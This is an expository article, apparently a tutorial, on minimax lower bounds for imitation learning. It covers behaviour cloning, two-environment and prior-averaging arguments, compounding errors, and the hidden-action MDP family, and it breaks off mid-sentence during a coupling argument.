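# Minimax lower bounds for imitation learning from indistinguishable Markov decision processes

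## Learning from demonstrations and what a minimax lower bound says

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of an expert. The recordings show which action the expert took in each situation but contain no rewards. Researchers then compare the policy's performance with the expert's. Engineers use imitation learning when demonstrating the desired behaviour is easier than specifying a reward for it, as in robotics, self-driving cars and, more recently, distillation, where a small language model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

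Much of the theory concerns how much worse the learner performs than the expert. An upper bound limits this loss for a particular algorithm and a given number of recordings. A lower bound applies to every algorithm and shows that some loss is unavoidable. The usual proof uses two or more environments that produce the same recordings but require different actions in a state that the recordings missed.

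### Environments, policies and values

A finite-horizon Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P, a reward function r and a horizon H, the number of steps. At each step t, the agent in state sₜ picks an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) between 0 and 1. The next state comes from a distribution that depends only on sₜ, aₜ and t.

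As an example, suppose a warehouse cart makes runs of H = 50 steps and has two actions, left and right. Most runs start on the main track, where either action moves the cart forward and earns 1 per step. The remaining fraction p start at a side door, where the track forks. On one branch, the cart joins the main track and earns the usual 1 per step. On the other, it falls into a pit and earns nothing on that step or any later one.

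A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state and at each time step. For example, a policy might always choose left on the track and flip a coin at the side door. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward of an episode, J(π) = E[r₁ + … + r_H]. If 1% of episodes start at the side door, the coin-flipping policy earns 25 on average in those episodes and 50 in each of the others, so its value is 49.75.

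The expert also has a policy, π*. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, such as steering left whenever the cart is on the track. A stochastic expert draws its action from a distribution, so it might steer left there 70% of the time. One recorded visit to a state therefore reveals the action a deterministic expert always takes there at that step, but gives only one sample from a stochastic expert's distribution.

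Suboptimality is the expert's value minus the learner's, J(π*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the policy the learner returns. Against an expert who always takes the safe branch, the coin-flipper's suboptimality is 50 − 49.75 = 0.25. The learner is compared with the expert, not with the best possible policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the expert may be any policy, so suboptimality can be negative when the expert is poor. The experts in the fork examples below earn the most the environment allows, so the learner can at best match them.

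Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning, without further interaction. In its basic form, the algorithm searches a policy class Π, the set of candidate policies, for the one that disagrees least often with the recorded actions. In the tabular case, where there are finitely many states and the policy can choose any action at each state and step, the fitted policy copies a deterministic expert wherever there is a recording and can do anything elsewhere. If every recorded run started on the main track, the cloned cart steers correctly there, but its action at the side door is whatever the fitting procedure left in that table entry. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that all deterministic policies that copy the recorded actions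 have equal likelihood, so maximum likelihood cannot be used to choose between them.

### What the learner sees and may do

A lower bound always concerns a learner with particular powers. Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish three settings, under the names no-interaction, known-transition and active.

| Setting | What the learner receives | What it may do while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | N full expert trajectories | Compute, nothing more |
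| Known-dynamics | N full expert trajectories, the starting distribution and the transition probabilities | Compute, including the exact state distribution of any policy it considers |
| Interactive | The expert's action at each state that the learner reaches | Act in the environment for N episodes |

The learner doesn't see the reward in any of the three settings. An interactive learner can take the expert's action at every step and so collect N ordinary demonstrations, and a learner that knows the dynamics can ignore that knowledge. A lower bound for either of these learners therefore also holds for the offline learner, but a bound for the offline learner may not hold for the other two. There is no such ordering between the interactive and known-dynamics settings.

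Papers define the interactive setting differently. In Rajaraman and colleagues' version, a query returns the expert's whole action distribution at the current state, whereas Foster and colleagues let the learner see one action drawn from it. The two are equivalent when the expert is deterministic. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes learners that observe rewards or the expert's estimate of an action's value. A bound for any of the three settings above does not automatically apply to those learners.

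### The minimax quantity

Call a pair (M, π*), an environment together with its expert, an instance, and let F be a family of instances. A learner Alg takes its data D and returns the policy Alg(D). The minimax suboptimality over F is

inf over Alg, sup over (M, π*) in F, of E[ J(π*) − J(Alg(D)) ].

For a given learner and instance, the expected suboptimality is the average over the random demonstrations and the learner's own random choices. The learner's worst case is the instance in F where this average is largest, and the minimax value is the smallest worst-case average that any learner can achieve. A minimax lower bound of ε means that for every learner there is an instance in F on which the learner's expected suboptimality is at least ε.

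The order of "for every learner" and "there is an instance" matters. If they are swapped, the claim becomes that every learner does badly in some single environment. This is false, because one possible learner ignores its data and always returns the policy of that environment's expert, so it loses nothing there. In a warehouse where left is safe, for example, that learner might always return "left at the side door". The problem is hard because no learner can do well in every environment in the family. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, in which for any learner there exist an MDP and a deterministic expert on which the learner's loss is large.

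The number of demonstrations N is also fixed before the environment is chosen, so the hard environment for N = 100 may differ from the one for N = 1,000.

A lower bound for part of the family F also holds for all of F, because shrinking the family cannot make the learner's problem harder. IISc's *Lecture 27* presents this as the first step of a general recipe for minimax bounds. This is why researchers can prove lower bounds on toy instances with two or three states, and why a bound that needs only deterministic experts also holds for a family that also includes stochastic ones.

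### A fork that the recordings missed

Suppose the warehouse has two versions, L and R. In L, the left branch at the side door is safe and the right branch leads to the pit. In R, the two branches are swapped. The starting distribution, the main track and the pit are the same in both. The expert steers left on the main track and takes the safe branch at the side door, so it earns 50 on every run in either version.

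Suppose all N recorded runs began on the main track. The learner then has N copies of the same run, and they would be the same whichever version it was in. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) notes that an offline learner doesn't know which action the expert would have chosen in an unvisited state, or what each action does there. Either fact would be enough for the learner to choose correctly at the side door, but these recordings contain neither.

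Let q be the probability that the learner, given these recordings, steers left at the side door. This probability covers all randomness, from the random starting point of a training run to coin flips in the finished policy. Since the data are the same in L and R, q is also the same. The learner errs with probability 1 − q in L and q in R. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

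A deterministic learner has q = 0 or q = 1, so it is certain to fail in one of the two versions. Choosing by a fair coin flip lowers the worst-case error probability to 1/2, and no learner can do better. If there are |A| actions and only one is safe, the same argument over |A| versions of the warehouse gives an error probability of at least 1 − 1/|A| in at least one version.

This argument does not yet bound the suboptimality. It assumed that no recorded run began at the side door, but a wrong turn there lowers the learner's return only if later runs begin there. If the expert never used the side door, a wrong turn there would be harmless, because a learner that copies the expert would never reach it either. The expert must therefore reach the fork often enough that mistakes there lower the learner's return, but rarely enough that the fork may be absent from the recordings.

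### Averaging over a prior, and comparing two distributions

One way to finish the proof is to choose the environment at random. Let a fair coin decide between L and R. A learner's worst case over the two is at least its average over them, so any lower bound on the average is a minimax lower bound. The average is easy to compute:

- With probability 1 − (1 − p)^N at least one recorded run begins at the side door. The learner then knows the safe branch and can avoid all loss.
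- With probability (1 − p)^N none does. The two versions remain equally likely given the data, any choice of branch is wrong with probability 1/2, and the expected loss is pH/2.

The best possible learner therefore has an average suboptimality of exactly (H/2) · p(1 − p)^N. The designer of the example is free to choose p. A tiny p makes the wrong turn too rare to matter, a large p puts the side door into the recordings, and the expression peaks at p = 1/(N + 1). At that value p(1 − p)^N is at least 1/(e(N + 1)), where e ≈ 2.718, which gives

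minimax suboptimality ≥ H / (2e(N + 1)).

For 100 demonstrations and 50 steps, this comes to about 0.09 of a possible 50 points per run. The loss is small, but its size matters less than how it scales. It grows with the horizon and shrinks no faster than 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues raise the bound to order |S|H²/N by using forks at many states and a new chance to go wrong at every step.

Their proof uses the same averaging on a larger scale. They draw the expert's action at every state and time step independently and uniformly from A, and build the environment around those actions. Given the data, the expert is then uniformly distributed over all deterministic policies that agree with the recorded actions, so at an unrecorded state any guess is right with probability 1/|A|. The method is still commonly used. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026), which studies learners that imitate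 several experts at once, draws the correct actions the same way and calls the result a Yao prior. The name refers to Yao's principle. A randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones, so against a fixed prior its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best of them. The proof can therefore treat the learner as deterministic once the environment is random.

Le Cam's two-point method, the other standard route, compares the distributions of the data instead of using a posterior. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the whole dataset in two environments. Their total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the dataset is always enough to tell which environment produced it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 15*, the best test for which of two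 equally likely distributions produced the data errs with probability ½(1 − TV).

To get from guessing to suboptimality the proof needs a separation d, a number such that every policy's suboptimality in environment 0 plus its suboptimality in environment 1 is at least d. Then for every learner

max(E₀[suboptimality], E₁[suboptimality]) ≥ (d/2) · (1 − TV(P₀, P₁)).

The bound holds because P₀ and P₁ overlap with total mass 1 − TV. On any dataset in the overlap, the learner does the same thing in both environments, so its two losses add up to at least d. The two expected losses therefore add up to at least d(1 − TV), and the larger is at least half of that. IISc's *Lecture 23* states the theorem for general loss functions that satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality.

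In the warehouse, a policy that steers left at the side door with probability q loses p(1 − q)H in version L and pqH in version R, so d = pH. The two data distributions assign the same probability to each dataset without a side-door run. They do not overlap on the remaining datasets, because the recorded turn identifies the version, so TV = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Le Cam's formula then yields (H/2) · p(1 − p)^N, the same value as before. The results match because the two-point method amounts to averaging over a prior that puts weight ½ on each of two environments. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives Le Cam's inequality from a general bound on average loss.

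Foster and colleagues have published a closely related example. Their environment has two states, and the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode. One state gives no reward. In the other, where an episode starts with probability Δ, one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 per step, and the two instances differ in which action that is. The dynamics are identical in both instances, so knowing them doesn't help. Querying the expert doesn't help either, because the starting state is random and an interactive learner cannot make the rare one more frequent. There is also no pit. A single wrong action loses only one point of reward if the expert takes over afterwards (a recoverability of 1), and the loss reaches H only because the learner can repeat its mistake at every step.

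With Δ = 1/(56N), they bound the total variation distance by 1/2 and get a lower bound of ΔH/8, or H/(448N). For 100 demonstrations and 50 steps, that is about 0.001, roughly eighty times smaller than the warehouse figure. The gap is an artifact of the proof, which uses a general inequality for adaptive learners with loose constants because they only wanted the rate H/N. Quoting such a bound as a number would require redoing the last steps exactly.

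The best proof method depends on where the uncertainty lies. If there are twenty side doors, each with its own safe branch, averaging over independent coin flips adds up the losses from all twenty, while comparing two environments that differ at one door captures only the loss from that door. Le Cam's method works best when the data distributions differ slightly everywhere, as they do with stochastic experts, instead of sharply on rare datasets. If one expert steers left 52 per cent of the time and another 48 per cent, no single recording separates them, and the bound depends on how fast the overlap between the two distributions shrinks as N grows. Foster and colleagues find that the loss for stochastic experts can fall as slowly as 1/√N.

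### Why the difficulty comes from finite data

The warehouse learner lacks only enough demonstrations. It sees the full state on which the expert acted, and its policy class is realizable, meaning that it contains the expert's policy. Here the class needs only two policies, "left on the track, left at the side door" and "left on the track, right at the side door". Under these two conditions, the loss goes away as demonstrations accumulate. If there are finitely many states and the expert is deterministic, the demonstrations eventually include every state that the expert reaches with positive probability, along with its action there. A learner that copies those actions starts from the same state distribution as the expert and takes the same action in each state it reaches, so its state distribution matches the expert's at every step through H, and it earns the same expected reward. The expert's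 choices at states it never reaches remain unknown, but the learner never reaches those states either.

Behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert can go wrong only at unrecorded states. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the chance that the expert is in one of those states at a given step (the missing mass) is on average at most (4/9)|S|/N. They prove this by bounding p(1 − p)^N for each state, the same expression that is maximised in the side-door example. For a finite realizable class, Foster and colleagues prove that suboptimality also shrinks in proportion to 1/N when behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the recorded actions low probability.

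The loss in a fixed environment can vanish even though the lower bound holds for every N, because the environment in the bound changes with N. If the side door is used in one run in 101, the formula gives a loss of about 0.09 at N = 100 but only about 0.00001 at N = 1,000. The bound for N = 1,000 is about 0.009, but it comes from a different warehouse, where the side door is used once in 1,001 runs. The 1/N rate therefore does not predict the learning curve in any one environment. In the first warehouse, the loss eventually falls exponentially with N.

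Without full observation or realizability, more data may not help. Suppose that the safe branch changes from run to run and that the driver can see which one is safe from a signal lamp that is missing from the recordings. The recordings then contain both left and right turns from the same recorded state, and the learner cannot work out which way to go today, however many recordings it has. Or suppose that two side doors have opposite safe branches and the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". Either policy then ends in a pit at one of the doors. Viano and colleagues study a subtler case, in which the learner can represent the expert's value function (the expected remaining reward after each action) but not necessarily the expert's policy. They prove that an important group of offline methods that derive their policy from such values can fail to match the expert even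 with infinite data.

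## Checking whether an example defeats one algorithm or all of them

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a policy is trained by supervised learning, its mistakes can compound until the loss grows with the square of the horizon. Their example of this concerns one bad policy in one environment where other learners do perfectly well, so it is not a minimax lower bound.

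### From error rate to lost reward

Ross and Bagnell studied a reduction, a theorem that turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for another. Their theorem uses how often a policy mispredicts the expert's action to bound how much reward the policy loses when it runs on its own.

Let the expert be deterministic, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at a state the expert visits, averaged over the H steps. Here ε is an error rate, not an amount of reward as before. The reduction then gives

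J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min(H, εH²).

Rajaraman and colleagues sketch the reason by summing over the time of the first mistake. Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it has made no mistake so far. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it earns nothing from then on and so loses H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is therefore at most

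ε·H + ε(1 − ε)·(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)·1.

Replacing every power of 1 − ε with 1 cannot decrease the sum and gives εH(H + 1)/2, which is at most εH². The loss also cannot exceed H, because the total reward available is H.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, a first mistake at step 1 contributes 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the sum, and one at step 51 contributes about 0.048. All hundred terms add up to about 4.9 points out of 100. The learner goes wrong in about 9.5% of runs and loses about 51 points on average in each of those. Both the share of runs that go wrong and the average loss in them grow with the horizon, which is where the H² factor comes from. With H = 1,000 and the same error rate, the sum is about 368, so a horizon ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large. If a mistake lost only one point and the learner then recovered, the loss at H = 100 would be about 0.1.

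The sum assumes that errors are spread evenly over time, but a real policy's errors may not be. Syed and Schapire prove the inequality without that assumption in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. They call a run good if the learner's policy agrees with the expert's at every state along it. The chance that an expert's run is not good is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps, which is εH. Good runs are equally likely under both policies and earn the same reward, so the learner can do worse than the expert only through the remaining runs, each of which earns at most H. The loss is therefore at most εH · H.

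This proof also shows why measuring errors on the expert's states is enough. Until its first mistake, the learner visits only states that the expert would have visited. After that, it may reach states the expert never visits, where ε does not limit its errors, so the proof has to assume that it earns no further reward.

### An example where the loss really is that large

An upper bound might be pessimistic, so Ross and Bagnell also gave an example with a matching loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the learner's total cost in that example as (1 − εH)J(π*) + εH². Here J measures cost instead of reward, so lower is better. The formula describes a policy that matches the expert with probability 1 − εH and otherwise incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step.

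Three states are enough to produce this behaviour:

| State | Reward per step | What the actions do |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, the start | 0 | a₁ leads to s₁, a₂ leads to s₂ |
| s₁ | 1 | Both actions stay in s₁ |
| s₂ | 0 | Both actions stay in s₂ |

The expert plays a₁ at the start and then collects a point at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. Another policy plays a₂ at the start with probability εH and copies the expert everywhere else. It can err only at the first of the H steps, so its average error rate on the expert's states is εH/H = ε. With probability εH it ends up in s₂ and loses all H − 1 points, so its suboptimality is εH(H − 1). For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the policy plays a₂ in one run out of ten and loses 9.9 points on average, just under the reduction's upper bound of εH² = 10. This is about twice the loss from evenly spread errors, because every mistake happens at the first step.

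The lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* contain a three-state example of this kind for problems without a fixed end. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. The faulty policy errs at the start with probability ε/(1 − γ) and loses εγ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is again 9.9.

The same effect was known in sequence prediction, where a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the predictor has error rate ε when it is given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes over H items is

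H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

At ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this comes to about 4.7, compared with 0.1 when the inputs are correct. The formula applies to a sequence of two symbols in which one slip inverts every later output until the next slip inverts them back. For small ε the count grows as εH², but on very long sequences it approaches half the items, because by then about half the outputs are wrong.

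### What behaviour cloning does on the same example

In the three-state environment, an expert demonstration starts in s₀, where the expert plays a₁, and then stays in s₁ until the end. A single demonstration therefore contains every state the expert visits, with the expert's action there at each step. A behaviour-cloning learner trained on it plays a₁ at the start, moves to s₁ and earns exactly what the expert earns. Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that behaviour cloning has zero suboptimality on this example, which comes from Ross and Bagnell, after a single expert trajectory.

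The faulty policy plays a₂ at the start one time in ten, although every demonstration shows a₁. A learner that minimises disagreements with the data would never return this policy. The example shows how much damage the policy would do if some learner did return it.

Adding a second environment doesn't make the example a useful lower bound. Suppose the second environment swaps the roles of a₁ and a₂ at the start, as with the two warehouses. Without demonstrations, the learner can only guess which environment it is in, and it loses (H − 1)/2 on average. One demonstration is enough to identify the environment, and the loss drops to zero. This is the side-door example with p = 1, where (1 − p)^N is zero for every N ≥ 1.

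*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) states the 2010 tightness result precisely as a claim that, in some environment, the worst-case ratio of suboptimality to error rate is at least of order H². This ratio can be large even when good learners reduce both suboptimality and error rate to zero.

The result still helps an engineer who has trained a policy and measured its error rate on fresh expert runs. If that rate is 0.1% and a run lasts 100 steps, the policy may be losing about 10 points, and no theorem that uses only the error rate, the horizon and the reward limits can guarantee a much smaller loss. A better guarantee requires knowing more, such as how the policy behaves at the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues used this argument to motivate DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert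 supplies the right action at those states.

### Error conversion and unavoidable error

The example conflates how much reward a policy loses at a given error rate with how large an error rate the learner must accept when it has only N demonstrations. The reduction converts error rate into lost reward and doesn't involve N. A minimax lower bound must address both questions in the same family of environments.

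For an upper bound, we can bound the missing mass and the horizon factor separately and multiply them. For deterministic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues multiply their missing-mass bound, of order |S|/N, by H² to get a suboptimality of at most order |S|H²/N.

A lower bound can't combine the error rate from one environment with the loss per error from another. In the three-state environment, each error loses as much reward as possible, but one demonstration removes all errors. By contrast, a warehouse can have many rarely used side doors where both branches rejoin the main track safely. The expert always takes the same branch at a given door, but a learner that has not seen that door can't know which one it is. The learner's worst-case error rate can't fall faster than 1/N, but its errors lose no reward. Multiplying this error rate by the factor H² from the three-state environment would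 give a bound that holds in neither environment.

The dangerous side door in the earlier example combines the two. A learner that has not seen the door errs in a fraction p/2 of runs, and only at the first step, so its error rate averaged over H steps is p/(2H). Multiplying by H² gives pH/2, which is exactly the loss, so the example attains the worst case of the conversion. But the unavoidable error rate is only of order 1/(HN), because the learner can be forced to err at only one step per run. The resulting bound is of order H/N, which is linear in H. Reaching H²/N requires an environment with unavoidable errors of order 1/N at every step, most of them followed by many more steps that add to the loss.

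Stochastic experts create a different danger, because the intermediate problem can be harder than imitation itself. The reduction still works if ε measures the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action distributions. However, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, that distance shrinks only at a rate of √(|A|/N), so the reduction, which multiplies it by H², gives a bound on the loss that shrinks no faster. They avoid the reduction and prove that copying the recorded action frequencies has an expected suboptimality of at most order |S|H² log(N)/N, regardless of the number of actions. At recorded states, choosing an action slightly too often in some datasets and slightly too rarely in others averages out. The errors may not cancel within a single dataset, so the loss there can be of order 1/√N. A proof that the action distributions are hard to estimate would therefore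 not show that the expected suboptimality must be large.

### Three checks for a claimed lower bound

A claim that covers every learner should begin "for every learner there is an environment". A sentence such as "there is a policy with error rate ε that loses εH²" is only about a policy. Claims about one algorithm can be harder to spot. For example, a paper might consider only warehouse R, where left leads to the pit, and analyse a version of behaviour cloning that steers left at unrecorded states. With p = 1/(N + 1), N = 100 and H = 50, this learner loses about 0.18 points on average. The loss depends on N, but a learner that steers right at unrecorded states loses nothing.

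**Does the bound depend on N?** If it doesn't, the claim may be about converting errors into loss. Rajaraman and colleagues also make this criticism of a later lower bound for discounted problems, published by Xu and colleagues in 2020, saying that it too rests on a reduction. A bound without N can still be universal, as in the warehouse with the unrecorded signal lamp, where more recordings don't help.

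A bound in terms of N, the number of episodes, also lets us compare imitation with other ways of learning. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) compare the imitation rate of |S|H²/N with the rate of √(H³|S||A|/N) for reinforcement learning, where the learner sees rewards but has no expert. To reduce the loss to a tenth, imitation needs about ten times as many episodes, while reinforcement learning needs about a hundred times as many. A bound in terms of an error rate ε would not allow this comparison, because ε doesn't specify how much data the learner needed to reach it.

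A lower bound for all offline learners must hold for behaviour cloning, and the reader can check this by hand. This involves writing down what N demonstrations would contain, fitting the policy and computing its loss in each environment of the family. If behaviour cloning does well in every environment at the stated N, either the proof contains an error or the claim doesn't cover all learners. The check takes a minute on the three-state example.

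| Claimed hard case | Covers every learner | Depends on N | Behaviour cloning fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states and a policy with error rate ε | No | No | No, one demonstration is enough |
| Warehouse R alone, with a learner that steers left by default | No | Yes | Yes, but only with that default |
| Warehouses L and R, with p = 1/(N + 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in at least one of them |
| Signal lamp missing from the recordings | Yes | No | Yes, for every N |

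The obvious algorithm to test depends on what the learner knows or can do. Behaviour cloning ignores the transition probabilities, so its failure is weak evidence for a lower bound when the learner knows them. In that setting, the hand calculation should use an algorithm that plans with the transition probabilities, such as one that tries to return to states in the expert's demonstrations.

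## Building environments that give the same demonstrations but need different actions

A lower bound of order H²/N needs a new chance of a costly mistake at every step, which the single side door does not provide. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues built a family of environments that does. According to their Theorem 6.1, for every learner there are an MDP and a deterministic expert such that

J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≥ c · min(H, |S|H²/N),

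where c is a constant that does not depend on |S|, H or N. The theorem covers offline learners and, as a later section explains, interactive ones too. The full proof is in the *Supplement for “Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning”*, where the theorem has the number 5.1(a).

### The hidden-action family

The designer first draws the expert's action uniformly and independently for every state and time step, which gives a table with a row for each state and a column for each step. The designer then builds the environment around this table, so that the expert's action is always the right one:

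| State | Probability under ρ | After the expert's action | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rare state | 1/(N + 1) | Reward 1, next state drawn from ρ | Reward 0, next state is b |
| The common state | All the remaining probability | Reward 1, next state drawn from ρ | Reward 0, next state is b |
| The bad state b | 0 | Reward 0, stays in b | Reward 0, stays in b |

There are |S| − 2 rare states, and ρ is also the starting distribution. In warehouse terms, every correct turn takes the cart to a random junction, usually the same busy one and occasionally one of many quiet ones. At each junction, one branch is safe and the others lead to the pit. The safe branch depends on both the junction and the step.

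The expert always takes the right action, so it earns 1 at every step, never enters b and has value H. A demonstration consists of H states drawn independently from ρ, each paired with the expert's action. The states have the same distribution in every environment in the family, so only the actions carry information about the table.

If the tables of two environments differ in a single entry, say the right action at rare state 7 on step 12, their datasets have the same distribution except when some demonstration visits that state on that step. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the probability of such a visit, 1 − (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N, which is about 0.63 for large N. So even a large dataset often fails to separate the two environments, and the same is true for every other entry in a rare state's row. With 102 states, two actions and 100 steps, there are 2^10,100 environments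 that differ in a way that matters, so the proof averages over all of them instead of comparing two.

### What the recordings leave open

The proof starts from the uniform posterior mentioned earlier. The probability of a dataset is the product of ρ(s) over all recorded states if every recorded action matches the table, and zero otherwise. The table's unrecorded entries do not appear in this product, so they stay uniform and independent of one another.

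Any guess at an unrecorded entry therefore fails with probability 1 − 1/|A|. If the guess fails on step t, the learner gets no reward on that step or any later one and loses H − t + 1 points.

The proof turns this into an expected loss by multiplying the chance that the learner fails at an entry by the chance that it reaches that entry. This is valid because the two events are independent given the data. Whether the learner reaches a state on step t depends on columns 1 to t − 1 of the table, while the outcome of its guess depends on column t. Time-independent experts need a separate analysis because repeating the same action at a state on every step would break this independence, and a single recording of that action would reveal the whole row.

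### The missing mass

Next comes the chance that a state is unrecorded. Let m be the expected missing mass at one step. A state with probability p stays unrecorded with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N to m. Counting the rare states alone gives

m ≥ (|S| − 2) · (1/(N + 1)) · (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N ≥ (|S| − 2)/(e(N + 1)).

The expression p(1 − p)^N also appeared in the side-door example, and p = 1/(N + 1) maximises it for the same reason. Now, however, the rare states contribute |S| − 2 such terms at each of the H steps. The common state has the remaining probability. The demonstrations almost always include it at every step, so it adds almost nothing to m.

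### The first unrecorded state

A learner that copies the recorded actions moves as the expert does until it meets an unrecorded state. Up to that point, each new state is a fresh draw from ρ. In the offline setting, the recorded states at different steps are also independent of each other. The probability that the learner meets only recorded states on its first k steps is therefore (1 − m)^k on average.

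The proof then looks at the middle of the episode. With probability 1 − (1 − m)^⌊H/2⌋ the learner has met an unrecorded state by then. At least H/2 steps remain, and it loses them all if it guesses wrong. Hence

average suboptimality ≥ (1 − 1/|A|) · (H/2) · [1 − (1 − m)^⌊H/2⌋].

When mH/2 is small, the bracket is close to mH/2, so the bound is of order mH², or |S|H²/N. When mH/2 is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the bound is of order H. We can combine the two cases using the inequality 1 − e^(−x) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·min(1, x). For two actions and an even horizon, the loss is then at least the smaller of 0.158H and 0.029(|S| − 2)H²/(N + 1). This bound holds for the average over the family, so it is also a minimax lower bound.

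The proof in the *Supplement* skips a small step. It equates the learner's chance of first meeting an unrecorded state on step t with the expert's for every learner, but the two are equal only for learners that copy the recorded actions. A learner that plays a wrong action at the common state on step 1 will usually be in b before it can meet any unrecorded state. Such a learner loses even more, so the theorem still holds, but a complete proof should cover this case. The value of playing on from a state on step t is the probability of the right action multiplied by the sum of one and the expected value from step t + 1. Raising that probability can never lower the value. Changing a learner so that it copies every recorded action therefore cannot increase its loss, so it is enough to prove the bound for learners that copy.

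### A worked example

Take |S| = 102, |A| = 2, H = 100 and N = 999. There are 100 rare states with probability 1/1,000 each, and the common state has probability 0.9. The inequalities in the proof give:

- Missing mass at each step: at least 100/(e · 1,000) ≈ 0.0368.
- Chance of meeting an unrecorded state in the first 50 steps: at least 1 − 0.9632^50 ≈ 0.846.
- Average suboptimality: at least ½ · 50 · 0.846 ≈ 21 points out of 100.

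Each rare state is missing from the recordings of a given step with probability 0.999^999 ≈ 0.37, so about 37 of the 100 are missing at each step. The learner has to fill in a table with 10,000 entries for rare states, one for each state at each step, and a thousand demonstrations of this 102-state problem cover only about 6,300 of them. A run that lasted long enough would visit rare states about ten times, and about 3.7 of those visits would hit an unrecorded entry.

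The true loss is much higher than 21. A copying learner makes its first mistake on any given step with probability g = m(1 − 1/|A|) ≈ 0.0184, provided it has made none before. It earns a point on step t only if it has been right on all steps up to t, which has probability (1 − g)^t on average. Its average suboptimality is exactly

H − [(1 − g) + (1 − g)² + … + (1 − g)^H],

or about 55 points. Only 16% of runs reach the end without a mistake. The proof's inequalities lose more than half of this because they ignore mistakes in the second half of the episode and treat every earlier one as if it came at the midpoint.

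This figure is also the exact minimax value for the family in the offline setting. If behaviour cloning chooses uniformly at random in unrecorded states, then by symmetry its expected loss is 55 in every environment of the family, and no learner has a lower average loss across the family. Behaviour cloning therefore does badly on this family at the stated N, so the family passes the check that the three-state example failed.

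With N = 99,999, the designer has to lower the probability of each rare state to 1/100,000. The missing mass is then about 0.00037 per step, and the chance of meeting an unrecorded state in the first half is about 1.8%. The inequalities give a loss of 0.46, and the exact value is 0.92. About one run in ten visits a rare state, and about one in 55 goes wrong. A hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the exact loss only by a factor of 60, because at N = 999 the loss is already close to its ceiling of H and no longer grows in proportion to 1/N.

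### Behaviour cloning reaches the same rate

For deterministic experts, no harder family of environments can improve the lower bound of order |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor, because behaviour cloning's loss is at most of this order in every tabular environment.

The earlier bound of (4/9)|S|/N on the expected missing mass holds for any dynamics, and the εH² reduction turns it into a loss of at most (4/9)|S|H²/N. A state with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. This contribution is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), the probability of each rare state in the lower bound, where it is at most 4/(9N).

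The constant can be smaller. The first mistake comes on step t with probability at most the missing mass at that step, and it loses at most H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over the steps, without rounding the largest value of p(1 − p)^N, bounds the expected loss of behaviour cloning by

(|S|/(N + 1)) · (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N · H(H + 1)/2.

For the example with 102 states, two actions and 100 steps, the bounds compare as follows:

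| Demonstrations | Lower bound from the proof's inequalities | Exact average loss in the family | Upper bound for behaviour cloning in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 21 | 55 | 100 (the ceiling) |
| 9,999 | 4.2 | 8.75 | 19 |
| 99,999 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.9 |

At N = 99,999 the last two columns differ by a factor of two, almost entirely because the learner sometimes guesses correctly. With a hundred actions instead of two, a guess would almost never succeed and the exact loss would be about 1.8. No other family of this size with deterministic experts could force a loss above 1.9, because behaviour cloning would have a lower loss. The number of actions doesn't appear in the rate because adding more only makes a correct guess less likely, which can at most double the loss.

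*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* restates Theorem 6.1 as a claim that there is an environment where behaviour cloning loses on the order of min(H, |S|H²/N). The original theorem is stronger because it applies to every learner.

For stochastic experts, copying the recorded action frequencies gives the bound of order |S|H² log(N)/N mentioned earlier. Rajaraman and colleagues call this policy Mimic-Emp and let it choose uniformly where no action was recorded. The proof uses a coupling, which compares two random processes by running them on the same random draws.

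Imagine that, before any demonstration, the expert writes down an endless list of actions for each state and step, all drawn from its own action distribution there. On each visit it crosses off the next action on the list and plays it. The demonstrations have the same distribution as before. Now compare two policies:
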